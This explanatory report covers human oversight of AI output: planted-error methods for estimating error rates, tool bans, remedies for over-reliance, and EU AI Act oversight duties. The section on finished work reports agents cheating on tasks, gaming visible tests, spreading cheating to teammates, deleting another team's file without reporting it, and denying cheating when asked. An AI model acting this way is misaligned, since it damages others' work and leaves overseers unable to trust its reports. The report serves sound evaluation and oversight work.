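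Public collections of complaints have the same weakness. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 unverified user reports of AI agents misbehaving, including 622 of destructive actions and 45 of agents tampering with tests. Tampering may be rarer, or users may be less likely to notice it than a deleted file. Nobody knows how many tasks the agents did in total, so the reports can't be used to calculate an error rate.

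### Estimating the true error rate

The manager would get a better estimate by asking an employment lawyer to review 100 of the 1,000 answers, chosen at random. About five of them will be wrong. If the lawyer catches 60% of errors, they will find about three, which suggests an accuracy of 97%, still too high.

The manager can correct it by planting errors. Someone adds answers that they know are wrong to the lawyer's pile, without saying which ones. If the lawyer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, their error detection rate is about 60%, and the estimate becomes

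error rate = share of real answers found wrong / error detection rate = 3% / 0.6 = 5%

This still assumes that the lawyer never rejects a right answer. If they also rejected 5% of right answers, they would reject nearly eight of the 100 answers in total, and the same calculation would give an error rate of about 13%. The manager could avoid this by having a second lawyer examine the rejected answers, or by planting right answers too and correcting for both rates.

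Chance also matters with so few errors. More than 90% of such reviews would find between one and six errors, giving corrected error rates from 1.7% to 10%, and about one in 20 would find none. But finding three would still be strong evidence against the manager's figure of 99.5%, because if that figure were right, a sample of 100 answers would contain only half an error on average.

Planted errors are useful only if they are about as hard to spot as real ones. If the lawyer catches 90% of the planted errors because they are obvious, the corrected estimate will be 3.3% instead of 5%. Writing realistic errors takes someone who knows the field. Past mistakes by the same AI would be more realistic, but they include only the mistakes somebody found, which may be easier to spot than the ones everyone missed.

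It is safer for the manager to plant errors in a separate review than among the answers that ordinary staff receive, because someone might act on a planted error before anyone could warn them. The estimate from staff complaints would also depend heavily on each complaint. If staff caught 10% of the planted errors, the manager would also estimate 50 errors from the five complaints, but a sixth complaint would raise the estimate to 60.

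### When specialists reject a useful tool

Managers can also be too quick to withdraw an AI. Suppose the company's lawyers notice and correct 30 of the chatbot's 50 errors, leaving 20. If they would have made 80 errors answering the same questions alone, the chatbot has reduced their errors by three quarters. But the manager sees 30 complaints about the chatbot and no count of the lawyers' own mistakes, and may decide to ban it.

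Some evidence suggests that specialists undervalue AI in this way, since only some of the endoscopists in the study of Barrett's oesophagus would recommend it for experts in the condition. But this was their opinion, and the study doesn't show that anyone kept the AI out of a hospital.

If an employer bans a tool that staff find useful, some may keep using it secretly. Some developers stayed out of METR's second trial to avoid working without AI, which shows that the motive exists. But declining to join an experiment is very different from breaking an employer's rules. Hidden use is also hard to measure, because people who hide it from their employer may hide it from a survey too.

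If employees hid their AI use because of a ban, oversight would get worse. The employer couldn't spot-check AI answers without knowing which ones they were, and an employee who found an error couldn't report it without admitting they had used the tool. Complaints about AI would stop, so the ban might seem to have worked.

### Why finished work is weak evidence

When an AI agent carries out a whole task, users often see only the result. The agent may have done the work properly, or it may have found a way to get credit without doing what the user wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

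In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the results for Claude Fable 5.2 and the two models that cheated most:

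| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The developer's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats, since the rates for Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A tidy result doesn't rule out cheating either, if cheating produces equally tidy ones. Someone who accepted 200 finished tasks like these from each model would have accepted about two cheats from GPT-6.2 Astra and about 126 from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

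In one scenario from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The user would see the extra space they had asked for and could miss the problem. A software engineer might think to ask what the agent had deleted, but would still have to check.

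Gray Swan's scenarios may offer more opportunities to cheat than everyday work does, so its cheating rates may be higher than those in a typical office. The company also didn't measure how often a user would notice the cheating, and some of it may be obvious to anyone.

Asking the agent whether it cheated may not help much. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

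Passing an automatic test is also weak evidence that an agent did what the user wanted, particularly if the agent can see the test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents. When the agents learned that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any work by other agents.

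A user who accepts an agent's cheating may also lead other agents to cheat. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing that someone had accepted a teammate's cheat. Rejection helped only partly, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In a workplace where agents share a record of finished tasks, one careless approval could lead to cheating on many other tasks.

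Experts who examine an agent's steps are more likely to notice problems. But in the study of 20 professionals, most of the experts who trained a model also submitted one with a hidden flaw.

### Which remedies help?

Many remedies make people check the AI's answers more, which does little to help someone who can't recognise an error. Lay people probably gain most from learning how those answers turned out, or from having a specialist measure the AI's accuracy.

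| Remedy | Main cost | Value to lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Time and effort | Small, though it can show them that they don't know |
| Rewarding accuracy | Money, and someone who knows the right answers | Some, but it can't supply missing knowledge |
| Links to sources | Time to open and read them | Good for invented sources, limited for misused ones |
| Expert review of a sample | Specialists' time | Indirect, by showing how far to trust the AI |
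| Planted errors | Writing realistic errors and removing them safely | Indirect, by correcting the expert's estimate |
| Feedback on outcomes | Keeping records and waiting for results | Good, if the results arrive in time |
| Training in AI literacy | Staff time | Uncertain |
| Training in the subject | Months or years | Good, but rarely practical |

Users can answer a question themselves before they see the AI's answer. O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment in which making people engage with a task first reduced over-reliance but took more effort. In the skin-disease experiment, answering first made little difference to final accuracy. A lay person's own answer may be only a guess, which they might be right to abandon. Answering first also takes much of the time that the AI was supposed to save, so it makes most sense for a few important decisions.

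In the film-question experiments, small payments for accuracy made people with AI more accurate, but still less accurate than people without it. Employers would also have to find out which answers were right before they could reward anyone. Rewards seem most useful for someone who can check but usually doesn't, such as a lawyer who files citations without looking them up.

**Links to sources.** O'Brien and colleagues also cite evidence that people rely on AI more when its output is harder to check. Links should help by making checking easier. A lay person can use them to find out whether a source exists, but judging whether it supports the claim often takes training. Links could also make an answer more persuasive to people who never open them, just as explanations sometimes make an AI more persuasive even when it is wrong. A short checklist might help, since most of the NASA scientists found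 invented citation details only when they had a list of errors to look for.

Software can also highlight the doubtful parts of an answer, but whether this helps depends on what it highlights. In one study that O'Brien and colleagues cite, highlighting parts of the code according to the probability the model assigned them did not change what programmers did.

If a specialist reviews 100 answers, the manager can estimate roughly how accurate the AI is, but the review finds only about three of the 50 errors. At ten minutes per answer, it would take nearly 17 hours. The specialist could find more of the harmful errors by concentrating on high-stakes answers, but the manager couldn't then use those answers to estimate the AI's overall accuracy.

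The mammography experiment shows that planted errors can reveal how often specialists follow bad advice, but not whether planting errors in everyday work makes people more alert. Lay people can use a related method without a specialist by asking the AI questions they already know the answers to, as the scientist did with the small data files. This works best when these questions are about as hard as the ones they need help with.

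A tenant who follows an AI's advice and loses in court learns something about the AI from the outcome, even without understanding the law. Records of outcomes are especially valuable when each person sees only a few cases, as clinicians did with the sepsis warning system.

But feedback can be slow and one-sided. If an AI mistakes a harmless mole for cancer, a doctor will soon correct the error, but if it mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole, the patient may not find out for months. An organisation that counts only errors that surface quickly will undercount the most dangerous ones. People may also react too little to good feedback, as participants did in the experiment where one AI did three tasks.

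Training in general AI literacy has a mixed record. Physicians who had taken a 20-hour course still followed errors planted in AI output, and a warning about ChatGPT's mistakes made students check its sources more but not its mathematics. Reminders tied to a specific task look more promising, since security guidelines led developers to accept insecure code less often. Those developers could already program, though, so a similar reminder might do much less for someone who can't read the code.

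### What EU law requires of overseers

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires assigned overseers rather than informal oversight for "high-risk" systems. These include certain uses listed in the law's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, and AI in some products covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices. A chatbot that answers general questions from staff would usually fall outside these rules.

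The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias, a term the article uses. All of this applies only "as appropriate and proportionate".

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). Neither article specifies how much domain expertise an overseer needs, or what share of errors they should be able to catch. An organisation could reasonably decide that someone who oversees a recruitment system needs to know about recruitment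 as well as AI, but it would have to work out for itself how much they need to know.

The trial of physicians with AI training suggests that awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard by itself. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person independently caught 60% of errors, together they would catch 84% (1 − 0.4²). In practice they would probably catch fewer, because the same lookalike could fool both.

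Neither article's requirements apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same dates for that article.

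A company that lawfully puts a type of system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The 2026 regulation also lets the European Commission limit Article 14, but not Article 26, for some regulated products when other EU laws protect people at least as well.

The same regulation weakened the Act's broader rule on AI literacy, which covers far more workplaces. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who used AI knew enough about it. Now they must "take measures to support" AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

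Organisations will also have to show that their overseers are competent. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often assume that an organisational chart is enough. The chart only identifies who is responsible for noticing errors. Testing those people with planted errors would measure how many they notice.
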